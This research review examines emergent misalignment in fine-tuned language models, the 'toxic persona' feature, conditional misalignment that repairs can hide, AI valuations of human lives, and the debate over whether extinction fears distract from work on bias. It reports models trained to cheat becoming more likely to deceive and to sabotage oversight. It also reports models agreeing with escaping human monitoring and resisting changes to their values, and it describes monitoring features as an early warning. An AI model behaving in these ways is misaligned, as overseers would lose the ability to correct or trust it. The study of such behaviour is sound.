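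Sparse autoencoders might help with the first difficulty. They break a model's activity into many features without anyone specifying in advance what to look for. Tripathy and Buckmann tried them on the mortgage model and found no feature for race, even though they knew the model represented race and they could change its decisions using that representation. Perhaps the model spreads the information over many features, or the autoencoders were too small.

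Arcuschin and colleagues had more success by studying only models' inputs and outputs. They had a language model read a sample of applications, suggest factors that might affect the decision and write versions of each application with and without them. The method found preferences that earlier studies of the same tasks had not looked for, including for Spanish speakers in hiring and for formal writing in loan applications. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method caught 85 per cent of the planted biases. However, it can find only factors that the first model suggests, and it requires repeating the same decision thousands of times with one detail changed. That is easy with a loan application, but a system that would try to escape oversight only when a rare chance arose might behave normally in every version of the test.

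## Narrow training that makes a model malicious in general

The models in the hiring experiments had small biases but otherwise behaved normally. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found broader misbehavior after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model began giving malicious answers on subjects unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

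How often the trained model gives malicious answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the original rates were 20 per cent of answers to eight questions that Betley's team had selected and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions that it had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the team changed the training requests so that users wanted the same insecure code for a security course. This suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

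Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment and compared the resulting model with a copy of GPT-4o trained on secure code. On a scale of 0 to 100, training on insecure code lowered the model's alignment score by about 30 points on a question about what it would do as ruler of the world. The score fell by 10 points on a question about gender roles and by 3 points when a user complained of being bored.

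The same training had therefore worsened the model's answers about both women and power. If both changes have one cause inside the model, sexist or racist answers could be a warning of hostility to human control. But if the training damaged the model in several separate places, one kind of bad answer would be poor evidence of the other.

### Training GPT-4o on bad advice

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues worked at OpenAI, so they could examine GPT-4o's internal workings for *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first checked whether anything was special about insecure code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. It then wrote a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. For programming, the researchers kept the original requests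 and generated new secure and insecure answers.

They tested each fine-tuned model on 44 prompts from Betley's team, including ten about health, seven inviting unethical advice, seven asking for opinions and five about power. An automatic grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical, so merely expressing a wish for more power would not count. The score therefore measures malice better than it measures how hard a model would be to control, since a system that sought power for benign reasons could also be hard to stop.

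Every set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed cash quickly rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme or counterfeit money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training simply wears away a model's safety training. If so, slurs that a developer had suppressed would return along with the other behavior it had suppressed. But Wang and colleagues got much the same result from a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, so it had little safety training to lose. Safety training did give some protection when they used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini.

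The o3-mini experiments also showed that a model can become broadly misaligned without seeing examples of malicious text. Reinforcement learning provides only a score for each answer, and rewarding wrong answers was enough to cause the misalignment. One of these models adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

### The "toxic persona" feature

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that found no feature for race in the mortgage model. It split the activity of one middle layer into 2.1 million features. They then narrowed these down:

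1. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after the bad training and measured how active each feature was.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen and kept the top 1,000.
3. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see whether the misalignment went away.
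4. They kept the ten with the strongest effects and read the texts that activated them most.

The third step, steering, works like the edit that removed bias from the hiring models, but moves activations along the feature's direction. The researchers limited the size of the shift so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". It also responded to jailbreaks that tell a model to play a character. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in this feature's activation alone separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one.

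Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, including villains. Villains are more likely than other characters to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens whatever makes the model write like a villain. The model then imitates villains' other behavior too.

This is the best evidence that hateful speech and hostility to control might share a cause. The feature also became more active in models that OpenAI had trained to cheat on programming tasks, which became more likely to deceive and to sabotage oversight. But this does not show that the feature caused the sabotage. "Toxic speech" is also a broad label, and the feature's strongest associations include words such as "killing" and "executions" rather than anything specific to race or sex.

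Other features besides the toxic persona also mattered. Several of the other nine concerned sarcasm, and one of them increased factual errors, which the toxic persona did not. Models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control or violated privacy, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

### An early warning and a quick repair

The researchers next mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000. Misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong or 75 per cent of the code was insecure. Activation of the toxic persona feature had already risen with 5 per cent bad answers, when the models still scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts. A developer who monitored the feature could discover a problem that ordinary tests missed.

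The misalignment was easy to reverse, at least by the same tests. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code left only 0.1 per cent of its answers misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent. On a wider set of tests, the rates of some kinds of misbehaviour did not fully return to normal.

Dubiński and colleagues found that such repairs can hide the problem. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The models then answered the usual questions well, but could still give malicious answers when a prompt resembled the original training, for example by asking for a reply formatted as a Python string.

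Diluting the bad data had the same drawback. When a fifth of the examples were insecure code and the rest harmless chat, GPT-4o gave almost no malicious answers to the plain questions, but 22 per cent of its answers were malicious with the Python formatting. Models misbehaved with this formatting even when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad. The early rise in the toxic persona feature may therefore have reflected existing misbehaviour that the 44 prompts did not trigger.

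The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave harmless suggestions to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its replies were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Similarly, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on harmful medical advice inside special tags misbehaved only when the tags were present.

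Even the security-course control now looks weaker. GPT-4.1 trained on the security-course data gave malicious answers when a prompt mentioned an educational purpose. In Nadaf's experiments on a smaller model, training on this data caused at least as many malicious answers as training on plain insecure code.

These results fit the symptom view's prediction that bad behaviour returns in situations the developer did not train for. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to pass a test. The fish recipes trained GPT-4o to behave badly when fish come up, and the usual questions don't mention fish.

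### One change or many?

Several papers from 2026 disagree about whether emergent misalignment has a single mechanism. Nadaf argues that the persona exists before the bad training begins. In Nadaf's experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model processed the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from the description. These differences gave a direction in the model's activity for each of four unrelated subjects, including code, and the directions overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

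Nadaf then removed these shared directions from the model's activity throughout a fine-tuning run. The share of malicious answers fell from 27.7 per cent to 0.0, whereas removing random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions without any fine-tuning made up to 45.4 per cent of answers malicious.

These results are striking, but the removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice in its training data, which makes it less surprising that the model did not become malicious in general. The experiment also covers only one model.

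Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, think that talk of an evil persona is misleading. They predicted which questions would go wrong before any bad training took place. For each of 822 prompts, they compared the model's activation *a* with its average activation *b* on the training prompts, and calculated a distance:

distance = 1 − (*a*·*b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The distance is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between this distance and how malicious the later answers were averaged −0.73, so prompts closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers.

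A general change of character should affect distant questions about as much as near ones. When Li and colleagues simply told models to be evil, the average correlation was only −0.08, though it ranged from −0.66 in one model to +0.69 in another. They also took a model trained on bad medical advice and removed the direction most associated with its misalignment, which cut the share of malicious answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent. When they instead removed the corresponding direction found in a model trained on insecure code, the medical model's share rose to 15.3 per cent.

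Other evidence also shows that how misaligned a model appears depends on the questions asked. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on wrong advice made more than 40 per cent of a small OLMo model's answers misaligned. The rates were generally highest on safety questions close to the training data, but the model also got worse on questions about its worldview, at a lower rate. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's activity before the bad training to explain 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between questions.

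The two accounts can be partly reconciled. A model could have a reckless persona from the start, and questions that resemble the bad training data could activate it more strongly. Li and colleagues themselves found very similar directions for bad medical and bad financial advice. The main conflict is over insecure code, which shares the common directions in Nadaf's experiment but has an almost unrelated direction in Li and colleagues' experiment. Nadaf found the directions by prompting the original model, while Li and colleagues extracted theirs from fine-tuned models, so the two experiments may have measured different things.

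Schreiber and Goldstein offer a more practical explanation, which is that developers train for too long. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and only the two largest instruction-trained models became misaligned in both runs. Models that became misaligned had already learned 93 per cent of the task on average, so stopping early would have avoided most of the misalignment. Stopping early did not work for training on reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, and stopping in time always meant losing more than a tenth of what the training was supposed to teach.

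Zhang and colleagues also found that misalignment usually grew as a model learned its training data better, and that changing the learning schedule did not help. In another experiment, they trained models on chemistry answers that people had posted on a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. The villain theory does not easily explain this, since it is hard to see why good chemistry answers would evoke a villain.

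Changing the pretraining text doesn't seem to prevent the problem either. The four models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had different pretraining data, and one had extra material about well-behaved AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

### Prejudice and hostility to oversight rise together

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured prejudice and hostility to control separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 bad training sets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training. The discrimination test describes an ambiguous situation and invites a stereotyped guess, but the right answer is that there is not enough information. The test for what they call anti-human sentiment measures whether the model agrees with statements in favour of AI gaining power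 or escaping human monitoring.

They express each change as a share of the room there was for the model to get worse:

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

Here *r* and *r*′ are the rates of bad answers before and after fine-tuning. If a model made stereotyped guesses 10 per cent of the time before and 28 per cent after, Δ would be 0.18 / 0.90, or 0.2.

| Model | Discrimination | Abusive speech | Attitudes against human oversight |
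|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.698 | 0.644 | 0.462 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.333 | 0.311 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.245 | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.207 | 0.173 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.224 | 0.162 | 0.254 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.170 | 0.191 | 0.244 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.066 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Average | 0.236 | 0.213 | 0.232 |
| Average after training on good answers | −0.007 | −0.001 | 0.002 |

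The three kinds of misbehaviour rose by similar amounts, and models that changed a lot on one usually changed a lot on the others. Training on good answers, mostly to the same prompts, had almost no effect. Training on bad answers in subjects such as car repair and school maths can therefore make a model both more prejudiced and more hostile to oversight.

A common cause could explain these results, but false statements and deception also rose, so the training may have made answers worse in general. The pattern across models is also weak evidence for one. The fine-tuning method may barely have affected Qwen3.8 because of its unusual architecture, and a model that hardly changes will score near zero on every measure. Agreeing with a statement against human monitoring is also very different from evading it.

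Discrimination also diverged from the other measures more often than abusive speech did. Models trained on insecure code gave no malicious answers to the eight original questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18, which a developer relying on those questions would have missed. Abusive speech and opposition to oversight both closely followed the usual misalignment score, so hostile language may be a better warning sign than stereotyped guesses.

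The results also count against Schreiber and Goldstein's finding that larger models are more vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between size and vulnerability, and the worst affected model was one of the smaller ones. But they trained each combination only once and relied mainly on other models to grade the answers.

### Sexist answers from lessons in animal breeding

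Prejudice can also appear without any general malice. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on 1,000 examples in which choosing by sex is normal, such as breeding farm animals. They removed the few examples that an automatic judge flagged as misaligned. Then they asked the models 1,000 questions about men and women, many of them about fairness at work.

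| Model | Misaligned answers on gender equality, before | After | Misaligned answers to general questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 43.6% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.4% | 51.1% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

The general questions were the eight that Betley's team had used to reveal emergent misalignment. The models became much more sexist but hardly more malicious. Their small size probably does not fully explain this, since training on wrong advice made a similarly small OLMo model malicious in more than 40 per cent of its answers.

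Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion. They had designed the test questions to resemble the training questions in structure, and the models represented the two in similar ways. Fine-tuning that changed how a model processed questions about livestock also changed how it processed questions about employees. The researchers repeated the experiment with privacy and physical safety. The directions behind the three kinds of bad answer were almost at right angles to one another, which is evidence against a single "evilness" direction.

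The effect also appeared with examples from Dolly, a popular collection of training data. The 391 selected examples were harmless questions that ask the reader to choose between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. After training on these, models were more likely to single out groups, such as older or disabled applicants, as people to avoid hiring.

In the privacy version, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, a common precaution, did not reliably reduce the problem, but 50 good examples about user privacy brought it down to the original rate. Developers can add such examples only if they already know which subject will go wrong. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the danger, which supports the symptom view in one respect.

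None of these studies reports the reverse experiment, which would train a model on openly racist or sexist text and test whether it becomes hostile to human oversight. The closest is training on a set of 90 individually harmless facts that together imply the speaker is Hitler. Dubiński and colleagues include this set among those that cause broad misalignment. But Hitler is associated with conquest as much as with racism, so the result can't show that the racism causes the broader misalignment.

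### What a shared cause would mean

If something like the toxic persona feature underlies both hateful speech and hostility to oversight, a developer whose chatbot began producing slurs after fine-tuning would have good reason to test for much more than slurs. The symptom view would also gain some support from the fact that researchers found the effect by accident.

Most prejudice in language models may have other causes. GPT-2 linked African American English with negative stereotypes even though it had not been fine-tuned on bad examples. Models that screen résumés tend to favour women and Black applicants, which is hard to attribute to a toxic persona. xAI traced Grok's praise of Hitler to three lines in a prompt.

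A shared cause would also weaken the symptom view in one respect, because models would be easier to control if developers could monitor and suppress a single feature. If Li and colleagues are right that the effect depends on each training set, developers have no such feature to target, and hateful speech is a less reliable sign of how a model would respond to human control.

Even with a common cause, polite answers would not show that a model is safe. The models that OpenAI trained to cheat at programming scored zero for misalignment on the 44 prompts, although they had become more likely to sabotage oversight.

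## Models that value human lives unequally

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Utility Engineering* that ordinary chatbots already have values that nobody chose, even without the training on bad examples that made models malicious in the fine-tuning experiments. They calculate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If they are right, some prejudice is part of a model's goals and not just its wording.

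### From forced choices to exchange rates

Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, worked in three steps:

1. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty.
2. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the two outcomes.
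3. They gave each outcome a utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose.

Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, so the utility of an outcome *x* is a random quantity with mean μ(*x*) and variance σ²(*x*). The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( [μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)] / √[σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)] )

Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If two outcomes have the same mean utility, the formula gives Φ(0), or 50 per cent.

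To compare lives, the researchers varied the number of people *N* in an outcome and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as a given number in the other. Suppose the utility of saving *N* people is 0.5 ln *N* + 1.15 in country A and 0.5 ln *N* in country B. Saving one person in A has a utility of 1.15, because ln 1 is 0. Saving *N* people in B has the same utility when 0.5 ln *N* = 1.15, which gives *N* ≈ 10, so one life in A is worth about ten in B.

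A model can have this exchange rate without always choosing to save the person in A. If each outcome has a variance of 0.5, it would save one person in A rather than one in B with probability Φ(1.15), or about 87 per cent.

The rate also depends heavily on *a*, which measures how much the model responds to the number of people. If *a* were 0.25 for both countries, the same gap of 1.15 would make one life in A worth about 100 in B. An extreme exchange rate may therefore mean that a model strongly favours one country, or that it hardly distinguishes saving one person from saving fifty.

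### What the researchers found

GPT-4o ranked American lives well below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. It also valued one atheist life as much as roughly ten Christian lives. As in the hiring experiments, the bias did not simply favour historically favoured groups. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may generate a denial if someone asks it directly whether it has such preferences.

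Among 23 models, the more capable ones had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1 per cent. The researchers also predicted utilities from the models' internal activity, with greater accuracy in larger models.

Mazeika and colleagues then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions, although the models were only answering questions about what they would do.

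### Why unequal values would matter for control

If an AI agent distributing medicine after an earthquake merely tended to use offensive language, a filter on its messages might be enough. But if it acted on a stable ranking of nationalities, that ranking would affect every shipment, including in situations its developer had never tested, and its messages could still be polite.

The same utilities also cover outcomes that bear directly on control. GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the models being less willing to have their values changed. They add that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes. They also found that larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

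If this account is right, prejudice and resistance to correction are both part of a single system of values that developers did not choose. That would strongly support the symptom view. The researchers suspect that the values come largely from pretraining text, because different companies' models had increasingly similar utilities as they became more capable.

The researchers propose changing a model's utilities directly, which they call utility control. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having one Llama model play six Americans per question, with profiles drawn from census data, and fine-tuned a smaller Llama model to match the assembly's votes. The smaller model's agreement with the majority on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, and its political slant visibly shrank.

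This shows that developers can change a model's stated preferences, and that the change carries over to questions outside the training set. But the simulated citizens could inherit the prejudices of the model that generated them. An assembly of Americans, real or simulated, might also have its own reasons to value American lives above others.

### "No preference"

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that GPT-4o's unequal valuations of human lives came from forcing it to choose. They asked it to compare lives in every pair of 11 countries, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in 100 per cent of comparisons.

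Khan and colleagues found similar instability in wider experiments. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, then reversed the order of the possible answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. They concluded that a model's apparent preferences are largely a product of how researchers ask for them.

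Mazeika and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They found that a model with no preference often picks "A" whichever outcome is listed first. They averaged over both orders, so such a model would count as indifferent, and its exchange rate between lives in different countries would be one to one. Being forced to choose therefore does not by itself explain the inequality.

"No preference" may also be an answer GPT-4o has learned to give. The model could rate all lives as equal on a questionnaire and still favour some when it has to decide, much as overt and covert bias differed in the dialect experiments.

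Whether a test is more informative with or without a neutral option depends on the decision. A charity can often divide its money equally, so a model that takes the neutral option whenever it has one might do little harm there. A hospital with one ventilator and two patients has to choose between them, so a test that forces a choice is more informative in that case.

### The same question in a school essay

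Mazeika and colleagues also found that utilities mostly stayed the same despite translation into other languages, typing errors, new labels for the options and long passages of unrelated software code. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) used a more demanding test, in which five models made the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and also with no task.

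The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed across the five settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the ranking of human lives in different regions was among the least stable. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest.

A shift of that size would shrink a tenfold preference for one nationality but not eliminate it. But averaged across the models, a tenth of pairs shifted by a factor of 22 or more, so a single published exchange rate could badly mispredict how a model would choose elsewhere.

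The most capable of the five, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also the most sensitive to the setting. In the school essay, for six of seven world regions, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other settings. A model can evidently have coherent preferences within one setting and different ones in another, which counts against the idea that models have a single value system that becomes firmer as they become more capable.

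Because the changes were systematic, an agent could treat people equally in a safety test and unequally in its actual work. Trhlik and colleagues did not determine whether the models' own preferences changed or only their guesses about what a user wanted.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when models estimate how much a person would pay for things. The difference in price between two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them, but the models' answers did not fit any single utility function. The study concerns models' judgements of other people's preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about the models' own values.

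### Newer models

The pseudonymous blogger arctotherium (2025), in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*, ran the published code on models available in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still valued Nigerians most and Americans and Europeans much less. GPT-5 valued lives almost equally across countries, and Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the top nationality only 33 per cent more than the bottom one. But most models valued white lives far below those of other races, and GPT-5 valued them only about a twentieth as much.

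These are one person's informal tests, limited by cost, and the results depended on the wording. Gemini valued white lives about half as much as the others when asked about years of healthy life, a much smaller gap than when asked about saving people from terminal illness.

Grok 4 Fast was the only model tested that valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex. The blogger thought xAI had done this deliberately because it matched Musk's views, but had no direct evidence. If xAI did choose these values, then developers can set a model's values when they try, which would count against the symptom view.

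Zhou and Ackerman (2026) replicated the result more carefully in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over religions, nationalities, animals and policies. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the same study, the models again rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above people from Western Europe.

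### Whether the rankings affect conduct

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They asked for essays, translations, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and told each model that if its text won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking. Three other models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

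Earlier in 2026, Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied a wider range of behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then gave the models separate tasks involving the same recipients.

| Behaviour | Study | Did the model's ranking predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Slama and colleagues | Yes, in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
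| Refusing to give that advice | Slama and colleagues | Yes, with more refusals for recipients ranked lower (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Slama and colleagues | Slightly in two models, in the opposite direction in one, and not in the other two |
| Completing multi-step tasks with software tools | Slama and colleagues | No effect found, but the test could have missed a small one |
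| Writing well to win funding for an outcome | Zhou and Ackerman | No. The text for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, close to chance |

The writing test could detect changes in effort. When Zhou and Ackerman told the models to do their best, their texts won 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Models also wrote worse when success would fund something plainly harmful, such as bioweapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. The models could therefore respond to the stakes in a prompt, but the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve their writing.

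*Do LLMs Have Desires?* concludes that preferences found through paired choices are probably not a safety concern. This conclusion is more convincing for loss of control than for prejudice. The severe loss-of-control scenarios involve a system that pursues its goals, and a model that puts no extra effort into the outcomes it ranks highest does not appear to be pursuing them. However, Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and they acknowledge that models could make this extra effort in other settings or that later systems could do so.

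An unequal ranking can do harm even if it does not motivate the model, for example when a model advises a donor to choose one recipient over another. Slama and colleagues found that preferences matched behaviour most closely in donation advice. Their prompt told the model that the choice was subjective, which may have encouraged it to follow its own ranking. The recipients also differed in the work they did, so the study does not establish that a model would direct aid by nationality. A more direct test would have an agent divide a relief budget between countries, with equal shares allowed.

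## The charge that fear of future AI distracts from discrimination

Even if prejudiced outputs and the control problem have different causes, work on them may compete for the same attention and money. The argument over this became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed it. The letter asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilisation, but it also raised more immediate worries, such as propaganda and job losses. It also called for audits, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm.

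The letter's first footnote cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They argued that internet text overrepresents dominant views, so models trained on it reproduce prejudice. They also argued that fluent output misleads readers into thinking a model understands what it writes. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper.

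The four replied within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but objected to its focus on hypothetical "powerful digital minds". In their view, the harms of AI come from the people and companies that deploy it. They listed worker exploitation, the mass taking of data, synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted regulators to enforce transparency and accountability instead of preparing for an imagined apocalypse.

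No major developer adopted the pause. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority comparable to pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio, fellow neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the March letter, the statement did not mention any present harm.

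### What the charge says

Critics charge that warnings about extinction divert attention, money and legislation from people whom AI already harms. They say that journalists and politicians discuss superintelligence instead of biased hiring software, funders pay for research on deception instead of discrimination, and legislators write rules for disasters that may never happen. Each claim needs its own evidence, because newspapers could cover both problems equally well while funders supported only one.

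Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this charge the "Distraction Argument". They say the critics who make it object mainly to "deferred justice", in which equality has to wait until somebody has dealt with speculative future risks.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made a more radical argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Broadly, their followers hope that technology will transform humanity, or give great moral weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to eugenics. Julian Huxley, for example, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society.

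Silva (2026) reports in *Whose Safety?* that Gebru and Torres argue the bundle took over the eugenicists' ideas about IQ and pairs a promise of utopia with a threat of apocalypse. The threat makes the bundle's followers want to build superintelligence first, rather than stop trying to build it. If so, fear of extinction helps drive the race as well as distracting from the people it already harms. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems for defined tasks, because they can test such systems properly.

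Silva extends the argument by drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who holds that modern Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he were all of humanity. On this view, a definition of AI safety also determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe rather than only as bias.

The history of an idea can't settle whether it is true. A system that could escape human control would be just as dangerous even if the first people to worry about it had held repugnant beliefs. But the history matters when researchers in a field rely on their own judgement about which harms are severe, since that judgement may reflect who they are. If Silva's version is right, work on safety will also overlook harm to Black people even when safety methods cause it, and researchers can check whether this happens.

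### The replies

Some people who fear extinction accept that they rank it above discrimination and think they are right to. Silva cites a June 2023 interview in which Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about present dangers such as biometric surveillance. Tegmark replied that extinction was not necessarily far off and that after it "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton, asked about the risks that Gebru had raised, called the prospect of machines replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

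The expected number of deaths supports concern about future AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) cites a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent. In a population of eight billion, that is an expected loss of about 240 million lives. Even if the forecasters overestimated the risk by a factor of 30, the expected loss would be about eight million.

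This does not settle how to spend the next million dollars. Suppose a grant of that size would lower the probability of extinction by one in ten billion, which would save 0.8 lives in expectation. Researchers have shown that an algorithm used in American health care referred too few Black patients for extra help. If the same grant paid for an audit that found a fault like this and saved two patients, the audit would do more good.

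If possible future people count, and extinction would prevent the births of a thousand times as many people as are alive now, the first grant is worth about 800 lives instead of 0.8. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on longtermism, which Gebru and Torres reject, and on how much a grant can reduce the risk of extinction, which nobody knows even roughly.

Tegmark's reply also proves too much. Extinction would make cancer irrelevant too, but hardly anyone who fears extinction wants to stop treating cancer. Societies work on many problems at once, so the charge depends on whether work on either discrimination or future AI reduces work on the other.

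Other replies dispute the assumptions that the fears are imaginary and that the two causes compete. The fears are less imaginary than they were in 2023, since OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems during a hacking exercise, although this is a long way from extinction. Some remedies would also serve both causes, such as the watermarks and greater accountability that both the March letter and its critics called for. Casper had argued months earlier that opponents of bias should have been the safety field's allies.

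### Could prejudice build up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that present harms might themselves lead to a catastrophe. Most warnings concern what she calls decisive risk, in which a very capable system causes a sudden disaster, for instance by seizing control. Accumulative risk develops more slowly:

1. AI causes many separate harms, none of which threatens civilisation alone.
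2. The harms reinforce one another and wear away the institutions, economic stability and trust that help a society recover from shocks.
3. A shock that the society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Discrimination fits most naturally under violations of rights.

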